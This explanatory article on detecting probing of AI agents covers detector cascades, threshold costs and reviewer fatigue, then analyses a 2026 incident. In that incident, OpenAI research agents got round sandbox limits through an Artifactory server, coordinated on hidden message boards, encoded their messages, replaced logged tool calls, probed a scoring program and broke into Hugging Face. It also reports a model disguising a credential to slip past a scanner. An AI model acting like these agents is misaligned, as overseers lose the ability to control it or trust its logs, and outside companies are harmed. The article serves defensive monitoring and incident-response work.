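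It mentions an accuracy of 98.2% for some fast models planned for future use, but doesn't describe the test. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects rare events. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of the million sessions at the start of this section.

### Checking the flagged sessions again

The provider could reduce false flags by raising its detector's threshold, but then it would miss more probes. The usual alternative is a cascade, in which a cheap test screens all sessions and a slower, more careful one examines those it flags. Suppose the cheap test passes on 99% of probing sessions and 1% of the others, and a language model then keeps 91% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones:

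| | Probing sessions | Other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| After the cheap test | 99 | 9,999 |
| After the language model | 90 | 100 |

Neither test is very precise alone, but together they reach a precision of 47%. *Agentic Security* (2026) explains that the likelihood ratios multiply if the two tests make independent errors. Here the ratios are 99 and 91, so when both tests flag a session, the odds that it involves probing increase by a factor of about 9,000.

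The independence assumption easily fails. Suppose the things that fooled the first test also fool the language model in a tenth of the harmless sessions it receives, and it wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 1,090 harmless sessions then stay flagged instead of 100, and precision falls back to 8%. *Agentic Security* warns that two differently worded prompts to the same model amount to one detector that takes longer. A statistical count of tool calls and a language model that reads the conversation use different evidence, so they are more likely to make different mistakes.

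The language model also can't review sessions that the first test discarded. If that test looks only for unusual volume, the sessions of a clerk who tries to open one forbidden file a week will never be passed to the language model.

The main reason not to have a language model read every event is cost. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test with 422,509 computer security events a day. Cheap detectors produced 4,732 signals, which a program combined into 85 alerts for a language model. Another 21 rare and severe signals bypassed the model. Analysts received 42–47 alerts a day, only two or three of them false.

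The model calls cost between $0.07 and $0.76 a day, depending on the model. At the same price per call, running the model on every event would have cost about $340 to $3,800 a day. The faster model took 0.9 seconds per call, so one copy would have needed more than four days to process each day's events.

The low number of false alerts is encouraging, but the system may still have missed many attacks. In a related test in the same paper, one way of combining signals caught 62% of attacks, or 58% when some records arrived late or were lost. Also, the test covered ordinary computer security, where an event is easier to classify than a long conversation with an assistant.

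AI companies also use cascades to protect their models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one in which a small classifier screens every exchange and sends about 10% to a larger one. The system can tolerate many false positives from the small classifier because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one, so the pair costs roughly 43% as much as checking everything with the large classifier. The researchers set the large classifier to flag 0.1% of the WildChat conversations when used alone. On a million exchanges a day, that rate would still produce 1,000 flags.

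Another design runs the expensive check only on doubtful cases. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a classifier that is cheap to run has two thresholds. It decides cases above the upper threshold or below the lower one by itself, and a language model decides those in between. This saves money on both obvious attacks and obviously harmless requests, but a harmless session with a very high score gets no second check. When an alert could lead to someone losing their account, it would be safer to check high scores as well.

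### Google's detector and the inventory list

Google sells a cascade called Agent Anomaly Detection, which companies can use on their own agents. Google announced it at the Cloud Next conference in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. It is in private preview, so customers have to apply for access.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* explains the method with an agent that manages an inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting each time where the last list ended, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Every call succeeds, and no explicit rule forbids any of them.

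Statistical tests flag the session because it contains many repetitive calls. A language model then reads the full exchange and classifies the steady progress through the catalogue as systematic copying. If necessary, a third layer examines individual tool calls and their arguments. The resulting finding has "critical" severity and a probability of 95%, and includes a recommendation to limit the user's access to the tool.

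A count of denied requests would miss this pattern, but a warehouse manager doing the annual stocktake might produce exactly the same log. Google Cloud defines the probability as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly, and an anomaly can be harmless, as Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap implies. The customer still has to find out whether this user had a reason to list everything.

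Google's documentation includes no false-positive or detection rates for the product, so customers can't tell from it whether findings rated 95% are right 95% of the time. They could check by reviewing 100 such findings, of which about five should be wrong if the ratings are accurate. Google also plans to let customers write detectors in plain language and test them on past traffic, which would make it easier to measure false alarms before switching a detector on.

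According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the system works only if the logs include the text of prompts and answers and the customer stores them in the United States. The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also doesn't stop the first tool calls. An application can use a finding to block later ones. In the inventory example, the user may have most of the catalogue before the language model finishes its review.

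### OpenAI's monitor for long tasks

A second check is also useful when every step looks acceptable by itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with a model that worked on its own for long periods inside the company. In one case, a scanner blocked the model because its work contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and said so in its comments.

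OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the sequence suggests that the model is getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. Leaving the review to the user is sensible when the model has exceeded its task. It wouldn't help if the user had asked the model to test the restrictions, because the user would then be reviewing an alert about their own probing.

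To test the monitor and its other new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low-severity. OpenAI doesn't report the number of cases, the detection rate or the false-positive rate. The replays couldn't reproduce each situation exactly, so the model sometimes behaved differently.

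OpenAI's idea of low severity may not suit someone looking for probing. One of its low-severity examples is a model that noticed a missing resource, then logged into other machines belonging to the same user and tried but failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI saw no good reason for this. The attempts did no apparent harm, but a probing detector should report failed attempts to enter other people's machines.

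OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. In the several weeks after it began restoring access, it observed no case of the model seriously circumventing the safeguards. That is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI could have missed some cases.

### What settles a case

Once a reviewer has a flagged session, she needs facts that the flag doesn't include. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the detector's confidence was a good substitute for knowing who had set the goal, whether the work was authorised and what effect it had. Suppose an insurer's detector flags three sessions, each with twelve denied attempts to open claims outside the motor team:

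| Who set the goal | What the insurer had authorised | What followed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security tester told the agent to look for weaknesses | Tests of the claims assistant that week | Nothing | Authorised work |
| A clerk asked for his colleagues' claims | His own team's claims | He got two letters through another tool | Probing by the clerk, and a data breach |
| A clerk asked for a summary of claim 4417, and the agent tried other claims by itself | Reading claim 4417 | Nothing | The agent exceeded its task |

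A rule that counts denials gives all three sessions the same score. The reviewer can tell them apart only if the log links the user's original request to each tool call and she can look up permissions and test schedules. The authorisation has to come from a system the user can't edit, because anyone can write "this is an approved security test" in a prompt, and a language model that reviews the session might treat the claim as true.

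She can judge how urgent the case is from its effect, but a harmless outcome doesn't rule out probing. Snowflake's confirmed cases included attempts that its safeguards had blocked. If the insurer closed every case in which nobody obtained data, it would discard most of its early warnings.

Context can also hide real attacks if a company applies it too broadly. In Snowflake's trial with about 6,000 sessions from security testers, the system found risky activity by every participant but sent no alerts, because it accounted for the authorised scope of their tests. That is the right result if they all stayed within their scope, but the trial doesn't show that the system would have noticed a tester who went further, or a thief using a tester's account. The insurer should exempt particular systems, actions and dates instead of particular people.

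Some flagged sessions will stay unresolved after review. Snowflake's reviewers can confirm a finding, mark it as legitimate or ask for more context, and they must give a reason that nobody can later delete. Allowing "more context needed" makes the statistics messier, but forcing a decision would make reviewers guess in 26 uncertain cases. If they usually guessed "harmless", the company might later adjust the detector to ignore similar sessions.

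### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more probes but produces more false flags, so the best threshold depends on how much a missed probe and a false flag each cost. Suppose a review takes half an hour and costs £15, and catching a probe in time saves £500 on average. A review is then worthwhile if the probability of probing is above 15 ÷ 500, or 3%. The provider's original detector has a precision of 8%, so its reviews are worthwhile on average. They cost about £16,000 a day and save £45,000.

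Whether lowering the threshold is worthwhile depends on the precision of the flags it adds, not the average precision of all flags. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 93 probes instead of 90 but double the false flags to 2,000. Only three of the 1,003 additional flags would be real, so the provider would pay about £15,000 for the extra reviews and save £1,500. The change would lose money even though average precision, at 4.4%, would still be above the 3% break-even point.

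The cost of a missed probe is much harder to estimate than the cost of a review, because most probes lead to nothing but a few come before a very expensive break-in. The provider could set different alert thresholds for different tools, for example a low one for an agent that can change permissions and a high one for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

In practice, the number of reviewers often determines how many flags a team can handle. Google told SecurityBrief that a typical manual analysis of an alert takes 30 minutes. At that rate, 1,090 flags would take 545 hours, or a full working day for about 78 people, while the better detector's 190 flags would need about 14 people. Google says its AI agent cuts the analysis to 60 seconds, but this is a vendor's claim and doesn't show how often the agent is right.

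*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends setting the threshold by how many alerts a team can handle. This is better than producing 1,000 flags and reading the first 100, but it can hide a shortage of reviewers. A provider that raises the threshold until its ten reviewers can keep up should estimate how many more probes it will miss, and compare the harm from those probes with the cost of hiring more reviewers.

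Another option is to delay the decision. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, while ignoring them makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time" policies instead. For example, the provider could hold a weak flag for an hour and send it to a reviewer only if the account does something else suspicious. This would remove many one-off false alarms, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that can do damage in minutes.

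### Testing with planted probes

Reviewing flagged sessions shows how many were false alarms, but the provider also needs to know which probes the detector missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions won't help much. The detector in the first example misses ten probes a day among nearly a million unflagged sessions, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 of them to find one.

A provider can estimate its detection rate with much less work by planting probes. A member of staff uses a test account to run scripted attempts on an invented customer's records, and the provider counts how many the detector flags. If it catches 45 of 50, its estimated detection rate is 90%, though the true rate for that type of probe could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. The provider should remove the planted sessions from its other statistics, because 50 extra true flags would make the detector's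 precision look much higher than it is.

If the reviewers don't know which sessions are planted, the exercise tests the reviewers as well as the detector. Suppose the detector flags 45 of the 50 planted sessions and the reviewers dismiss nine of those as harmless. The whole process then catches 36, or 72%, and a better detector would prevent only some of the misses.

Planted probes show how well the detector handles the methods the testers thought of. Axelsson describes an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA, in which researchers inserted attacks into simulated network traffic. Detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors. False-alarm rates didn't rise, but Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless traffic had stayed the same. A good test should therefore use probes with new wording and tools, and harmless traffic from recent real sessions.

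Demonstrating a low false-positive rate takes a lot of harmless traffic. If a detector flags none of 1,000 harmless sessions, its true rate could be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false flags a day for the provider. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the provider would need about 30,000 harmless sessions with no flags.

### When normal activity changes

A detector that passes all these tests can become unreliable within two months if the company changes its agents. Khilar's fixed thresholds went out of date in much the same way.

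Tools that were absent from the training data cause particular trouble for detectors. Abbasi and colleagues found that the ranking of the detectors they tested reversed once fewer than about half of the tool calls in the test data involved tools from the training data. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely prevented this, because the detectors learned to work without them.

None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. It needed no training on either benchmark and had an AUC of 0.93 on the second. But with an openly available model and its standard decision rule, only 9.6% of the sessions it flagged would have been attacks if 2% of all sessions were attacks.

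The daily number of flags gives an early sign of such changes. If the provider normally gets 190 flags a day and they are independent, the standard deviation is about 14, so 260 would be very unusual. The cause could be a probing campaign or a new version of an agent. If nearly all the extra flags come from a version released that morning, the provider should look at the release first.

The obvious remedy is to update the baseline with recent traffic, but Axelsson notes that an attacker may gradually teach an anomaly detector to treat his behaviour as normal. Someone who adds one forbidden request a week could make such requests part of his own baseline. To reduce this risk, the provider can leave out sessions that are still under review, keep an older baseline for comparison, and repeat the planted probes after each update to check that the detector still catches them.

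### Reviewers who stop believing the alerts

The calculations so far assume that reviewers judge the thousandth flag as carefully as the first. At 8% precision, a reviewer closes about eleven false alarms for every real case. At Snowflake's confirmed rate, she would close 28. She might naturally start to expect the next flag to be false too.

Axelsson thought that operators would lose faith in a detector if even half its alarms were false. He based this on research into power stations, paper mills, ships and similar workplaces, and said that nobody had done such experiments in computer security. The 50% figure is therefore a rough guide, and the right figure for people who review AI sessions may be quite different. He also cites a point from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past a burglar alarm while the building is in normal use, because if he triggers it, staff who are used to false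 alarms are more likely to be lax. A prober could exploit the same tendency in reviewers by triggering many harmless flags before the real attempt.

Inattention can cancel out the advantage of a sensitive detector. Suppose a detector flags 90 of a provider's 100 probes, along with 1,000 harmless sessions. If tired reviewers recognise only two thirds of the flagged probes, they find 60. A less sensitive detector might flag 80 probes and 100 harmless sessions. If reviewers, with far less to read, recognised 95% of those probes, they would find 76. These recognition rates are invented, but a provider could measure its own with planted probes.

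Grouping flags with the same cause would save reviewers a lot of work. If a broken permission produces 300 flags in a morning, one person can investigate the permission, check that none of the sessions contains anything else unusual, and close all the flags together. The provider can also review each rule's record every month and change or retire rules that almost never detect a real problem, unless the problem is so damaging that detecting it once in several years would justify the rule.

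A language model's summary saves time too, but it may encourage reviewers to stop reading the log. If the screen shows "critical, 95%" above a confident explanation, a busy reviewer may agree without checking. The provider could ask reviewers to record their own verdict on a sample of sessions before they see the model's. Comparing the two would also show how often the model is wrong, which none of the three companies' published figures measure independently.

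## Escalation and response: the warnings before the 2026 agent break-ins

Suppose a reviewer at the insurer has read a flagged session and thinks there is a one in three chance that the clerk is probing the assistant. He is still logged in, so she can't wait until she is certain. Her possible responses differ in how much harm they prevent, how much they disrupt an innocent clerk's work, and how much they reveal to a guilty one:

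| Response | What a prober can learn from it | Who should be able to order it |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the account more closely | Nothing, if the assistant behaves as before | Any reviewer |
| Ask for verification, such as a new login | That something may have attracted attention, unless such checks are routine | An automatic rule |
| Slow the account down | Little, since a busy server causes the same delays | An automatic rule |
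| Remove a permission | Which route no longer works | The security employee on call |
| Suspend the account | That someone has noticed | The security employee on call |
| Stop the whole workload | That someone has noticed, if other people or agents involved are still active | The security employee on call, without the consent of the team that runs it |

Watching an account lets the reviewer gather evidence without warning the prober, which suits an account that can't do much harm. But if the reviewer only watches while the clerk opens another customer's medical file, the insurer has knowingly allowed a data breach.

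Verification works well against stolen passwords, because the real clerk can confirm a login on his phone in ten seconds and the thief usually can't, but it doesn't stop a clerk who is probing under his own name. The insurer can require a person to approve each of an agent's sensitive tool calls, but this only helps if that person reads them.

Slowing an agent down gives reviewers time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged about 82 actions in half an hour. A limit of one tool call every five minutes would have reduced this to six. A harmless agent under the same limit would finish late but lose no work.

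Removing a permission closes one route, but a prober who still wants the data may look for another, as the support assistant did with customer 731's letters. Whoever removes a permission should therefore keep watching the account. Suspending the account has a similar weakness if the prober has others.

Stopping a workload can destroy evidence, because a temporary machine's files often disappear when it shuts down. A pause avoids this and costs little, so even weak evidence can justify it. Suppose a break-in would cost £500,000, an hour's pause costs £500, and ending the agent's run would waste £20,000 of work. If either response would prevent the break-in, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of a break-in is above 0.1%, but ending the run is worthwhile only above 4%. A responder who can't decide should pause the run while investigating.

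The responder on call overnight must be able to order that pause alone. Responders have a reason to hesitate, because colleagues will notice the lost work but may never hear of the break-in it prevented. SANS, a security training organisation, summarises guidance that recommends a named human owner for every agent and shutdown authority agreed in advance. The owner can tell the responder whether the activity is part of the agent's task, but shouldn't be able to veto a pause, since the owner may badly want the results.

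### Nine weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI published a timeline of its own alerts in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which gives a rare view of how such decisions went in practice in the Hugging Face break-in. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often had no internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a server that OpenAI hosted for this purpose and that could reach the internet.

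| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | OpenAI's response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed | None reported |
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for each other on Artifactory | None reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | A team saw notes and disallowed internet access around this date |
| 26–27 June | Became administrators of Artifactory; scanned the research network | An alert on the scan; staff investigated and let the run continue |
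| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | An alert; staff took the server offline and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | None reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | None reported |
| 19 July | Took over a research cluster at OpenAI | An alert; staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | – | Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack |

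On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. One failed attempt in a large training run is weak evidence of anything worse, so blaming anyone for missing it would be harsh. Still, no permitted task needed Artifactory to contact Google Drive, and a rule against requests unrelated to software packages could have caught the attempt.

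Similar attempts were succeeding by 26 May, and around that date an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. This was 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had built the board with a shared password that OpenAI had given them for installing software, so every request on it came from a valid account.

The alert on Saturday 27 June was for a port sweep, a type of port scan. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run.

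OpenAI's technical report doesn't give their reasons. They may have taken the port sweep for normal work because ExploitGym is a hacking test. The sweep's target would have been a better guide than the technique, since the test asked agents to attack a particular program, not OpenAI's network. Responders could also have checked for new administrator accounts. The agents had created two within half an hour on the evening of 26 June, but OpenAI reports finding evidence of an unauthorised user only on 5 July. Alerts on every new administrator account would probably have been rare enough for someone to read.

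The outage of 4 July led to a much stronger response. Staff took Artifactory offline, saved its storage for investigation, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used to become administrators. But staff did not remove the agents' reasons for attacking the server. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

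Three attempts to use the rebuilt server to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, about 35 hours before one succeeded. A failed attempt on a route staff have just closed is unusually strong evidence, because they already know someone wanted to use it. After a repair like this, one such attempt should be enough reason to call a responder.

### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

The report mentions no further alert until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. That alert concerned unusual identity-related calls by accounts connected with Artifactory, and came from a separate break-in on OpenAI's own network. It arrived at 12:03 UTC, or 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

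Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, gained full control of a machine outside their sandbox and created another administrator account. They read the secrets at 14:43, so a pause within an hour of the alert could have prevented this. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

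OpenAI linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face only when the two companies compared evidence, since each company's log contained only part of the explanation. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation.

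### What the agents wanted

OpenAI invited two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, including the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

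Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to obtain a secret code by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the codes without exploiting anything. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained each code and reject any they had calculated.

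According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. Hugging Face and OpenAI's technical report had described the aim as stealing the test's solutions. METR's account seems more convincing because it draws on the agents' reasoning, and because many agents already believed that their tasks had no solution to steal. On METR's account, the attack was a clear case of probing, since the agents wanted to know what a check would notice. OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how agents obtained their codes, so the effort was unnecessary.

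The agents' motive could have helped OpenAI decide where to look. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they reasoned. A company can know both facts without reading any messages. It could watch runs on unsolved tasks more closely, or give agents a way to report that a task is impossible and stop.

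The agents often stated plainly in their reasoning what they were doing. OpenAI quotes one that described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" but continued. Others refused to take part. METR found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it, partly because they were inclined to help the other agents.

The agents' recorded actions were sometimes less reliable evidence than their reasoning. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had replaced a tool call, so the record showed one command while another ran. The cases it found were small tests aimed at the scoring program, not at people, though METR notes that better disguised ones would have been harder to find. These replacements are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed affected its logs, unless OpenAI means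 only that the logs accurately recorded what the agents' tools returned.

METR's investigation has limits. The investigators had so much text to review that they had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident, so OpenAI's own account is the main evidence of what its staff knew and when.

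### What Hugging Face's defenders could see

The first confirmed leak of secrets from Hugging Face's servers was at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last agent action its investigators recovered was about 58 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut the attackers' network access.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the attack with the help of a language model, which sorted its security records to separate real signals from routine ones. This is the cascade described earlier, and it eventually revealed the break-in through a combination of several signals.

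Later accounts differ on what caused the delay. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's longer report, several security systems produced signals, but nothing combined them or raised the severity of the alerts in time. The security company Anzenna says instead that the signals were "correlated correctly" but never triggered a page, an urgent call to the person on duty. In both accounts, the evidence existed during the attack. Paging seems to have been at least part of the problem, because Hugging Face responded by changing its alerts so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

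The signals were hard to interpret partly because so many actions failed. Fortune reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions investigators reconstructed achieved nothing. Hugging Face, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, describes the successful path as hidden among thousands of failed ones. Many varied failures are good evidence of probing, but they don't show which attempt succeeded. A second alert for an account's first success on a target after a series of failures could help a responder find it.

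A rule that checks only for damage would have missed some of the probing. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent made every destructive request to the company's cloud services in a mode that simulates the action without carrying it out. The sender can still learn from such a request whether it has permission. Logs should therefore record the mode, and detectors should count a simulated deletion as a possible probe.

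The attack was also very uneven. According to noze, investigators recovered these numbers of actions for each day:

| Day in July | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up communications |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Quiet reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Breaking into Hugging Face and spreading through its systems |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
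| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Copying data and removing traces |

Saturday's average was one action every 11 seconds, twice the average rate for the whole attack. Friday was the quietest full day, so an alert based on volume would have been least likely to trigger just before the break-in.

Nobody had these totals during the attack. According to Hugging Face's account on Schneier on Security, investigators reconstructed the actions afterwards from the agent's own logs, which they found in a sandbox it had used. The agents had also compressed and scrambled their messages, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after decoding the messages. Neither an analyst nor a keyword rule could have read the encoded messages, although they were in the logs from the start.

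Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the attack in hours rather than days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. An investigator who pastes attack code into a model and retries after each refusal looks to the provider much like someone probing its defences. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run on its own machines, so the stolen credentials also stayed within its systems. The insurer could prepare for this by choosing such a model, or arranging verified access with its provider, before an incident.

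### Where better detection would have helped

OpenAI's monitoring missed important events. Before the incident, OpenAI used language models to read its agents' chain of thought, the reasoning an agent writes as it works. These monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. As far as OpenAI's report shows, nobody received an alert between 8 and 13 July, when hundreds of agents were discussing their plans in text that such a monitor could have read.

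In May and June, staff saw the forbidden activity but the agents kept running, so wider coverage wouldn't have solved the problem. A team noticed the message board in May, and the responders of 27 June also knew about it. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 July didn't know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI's blog post says that some of the early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while its technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

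A shared incident record might have connected these discoveries. All of them involved Artifactory, so a responder who searched for earlier incidents on that server would have found a history of agents getting round its restrictions. A running score for each account is useful for the same reason. A port sweep during a hacking test may be tolerable by itself, but it looks much worse a month after the first forbidden internet access.

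The delay also gave the models time to learn. OpenAI trains agents by rewarding successful results, and some received rewards after getting round a restriction. The company's later review found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack. That model had trained while agents could use the first message board. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the old messages but not what the model had learned during that period.

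For the same reason, stopping the run on 27 June might only have postponed the attack. OpenAI would also have had to keep the tests off until it had dealt with the impossible tasks, the shared server and the model's training. It came closer to this after the July attack, when it shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, apart from one version that it found and stopped on 29 July.

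### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI has since changed its monitoring and its rules for responding. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement also covers ordinary use with tools. It is also adding decoys and more sensors on its machines.

When a monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

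This rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, the responders knew the activity was real but decided it didn't justify a stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe. OpenAI was still developing the severity levels when it published the report in August 2026. Its examples of behaviour that may require escalation include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which the June responders had found.

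A tired responder might still make the same mistake by marking a real port sweep as a "false positive" because she considers it normal in a hacking test. A stricter rule would let her dismiss an alert only if she could show that the agent had permission for the activity.

The time limits are also long for fast agents. If notification takes 30 minutes and the decision another 30, agents working at the pace of 11 July would carry out about 320 actions before the pause. Limiting an agent's speed as soon as a monitor flags it would reduce this number without requiring anyone to decide in seconds.

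OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond quickly. That would help outside working hours, but anyone who can trigger a severe alert could stop other people's work by doing so repeatedly. Automatically pausing the test first would be safer, because staff can reverse a pause. OpenAI is also building tools to stop every test of a certain type at once, and plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart.

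### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timing is plausible because the agents had regained internet access more than three days before the first confirmed leak and had been using the new message board for two and a half days. Many of them also described their actions in their reasoning.

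But the claim rests on a test run after the incident. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour. A monitor adjusted to detect one incident may do worse on a different one. METR didn't check the claim, because OpenAI's safeguards were outside its scope.

OpenAI also hasn't published the monitor's false-positive rate. METR says the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a 0.1% rate could produce 20 or more false alarms. Under the new rule, staff would pause any activity they couldn't clear in time.

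A fairer test would use a version of the monitor that OpenAI had finalized before looking at the incident. Staff could run it on the transcripts from May to July in their original order, mixed with transcripts from ordinary tests, and count the false alarms before the first correct one. They could also plant escape attempts in live tests, like the planted probes described earlier, and measure how long it takes someone to pause the run. Replaying old transcripts can't measure that delay, which matters because the agents kept running on 27 June as a result of the decision made after the alert.
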